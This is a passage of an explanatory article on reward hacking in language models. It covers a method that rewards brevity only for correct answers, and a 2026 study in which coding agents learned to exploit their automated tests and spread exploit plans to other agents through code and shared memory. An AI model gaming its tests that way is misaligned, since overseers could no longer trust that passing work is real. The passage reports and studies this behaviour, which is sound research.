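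To address this, Li and colleagues reward brevity only when the answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way got at least one correct answer in four attempts on 58% of problems, compared with 22% when the rewards were simply added together. Its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness.

Their method also tries to find out which reward should come first. It briefly trains the model on each reward alone and gives priority to the one that changes the model's behaviour least, on the theory that shortcuts usually require a large change. The method picked correctness in every setting they tested, but it might fail if the model already had a bad habit that one of the rewards encouraged.

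In Capture the Flag, the closest equivalent of this remedy would be to reward tags only in matches the team wins, but agents would then again face a long wait, until the match ends, to be rewarded.

### Few studies train the models together

Few studies from 2026 appear to examine reward hacking among language models that learn at the same time. Li and colleagues' experiments involve one model and no opponents. *Moloch's Bargain* has competing messages, but its audience does not learn to recognise false claims.

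A related study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), describes coding agents that learned in training to exploit their automatic tests and then worked with agents that had not received this training. The habit spread through code and shared memory, even from small models to stronger ones. Agents trained to write code also produced plans for exploiting the tests, and other agents carried out those plans.

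Unlike the FTW agents, language models can therefore pass on a bad strategy through ordinary text, without copying weights. But the coding agents did not train together, so the study can't show whether shared training would strengthen such a strategy or teach other agents to resist it.
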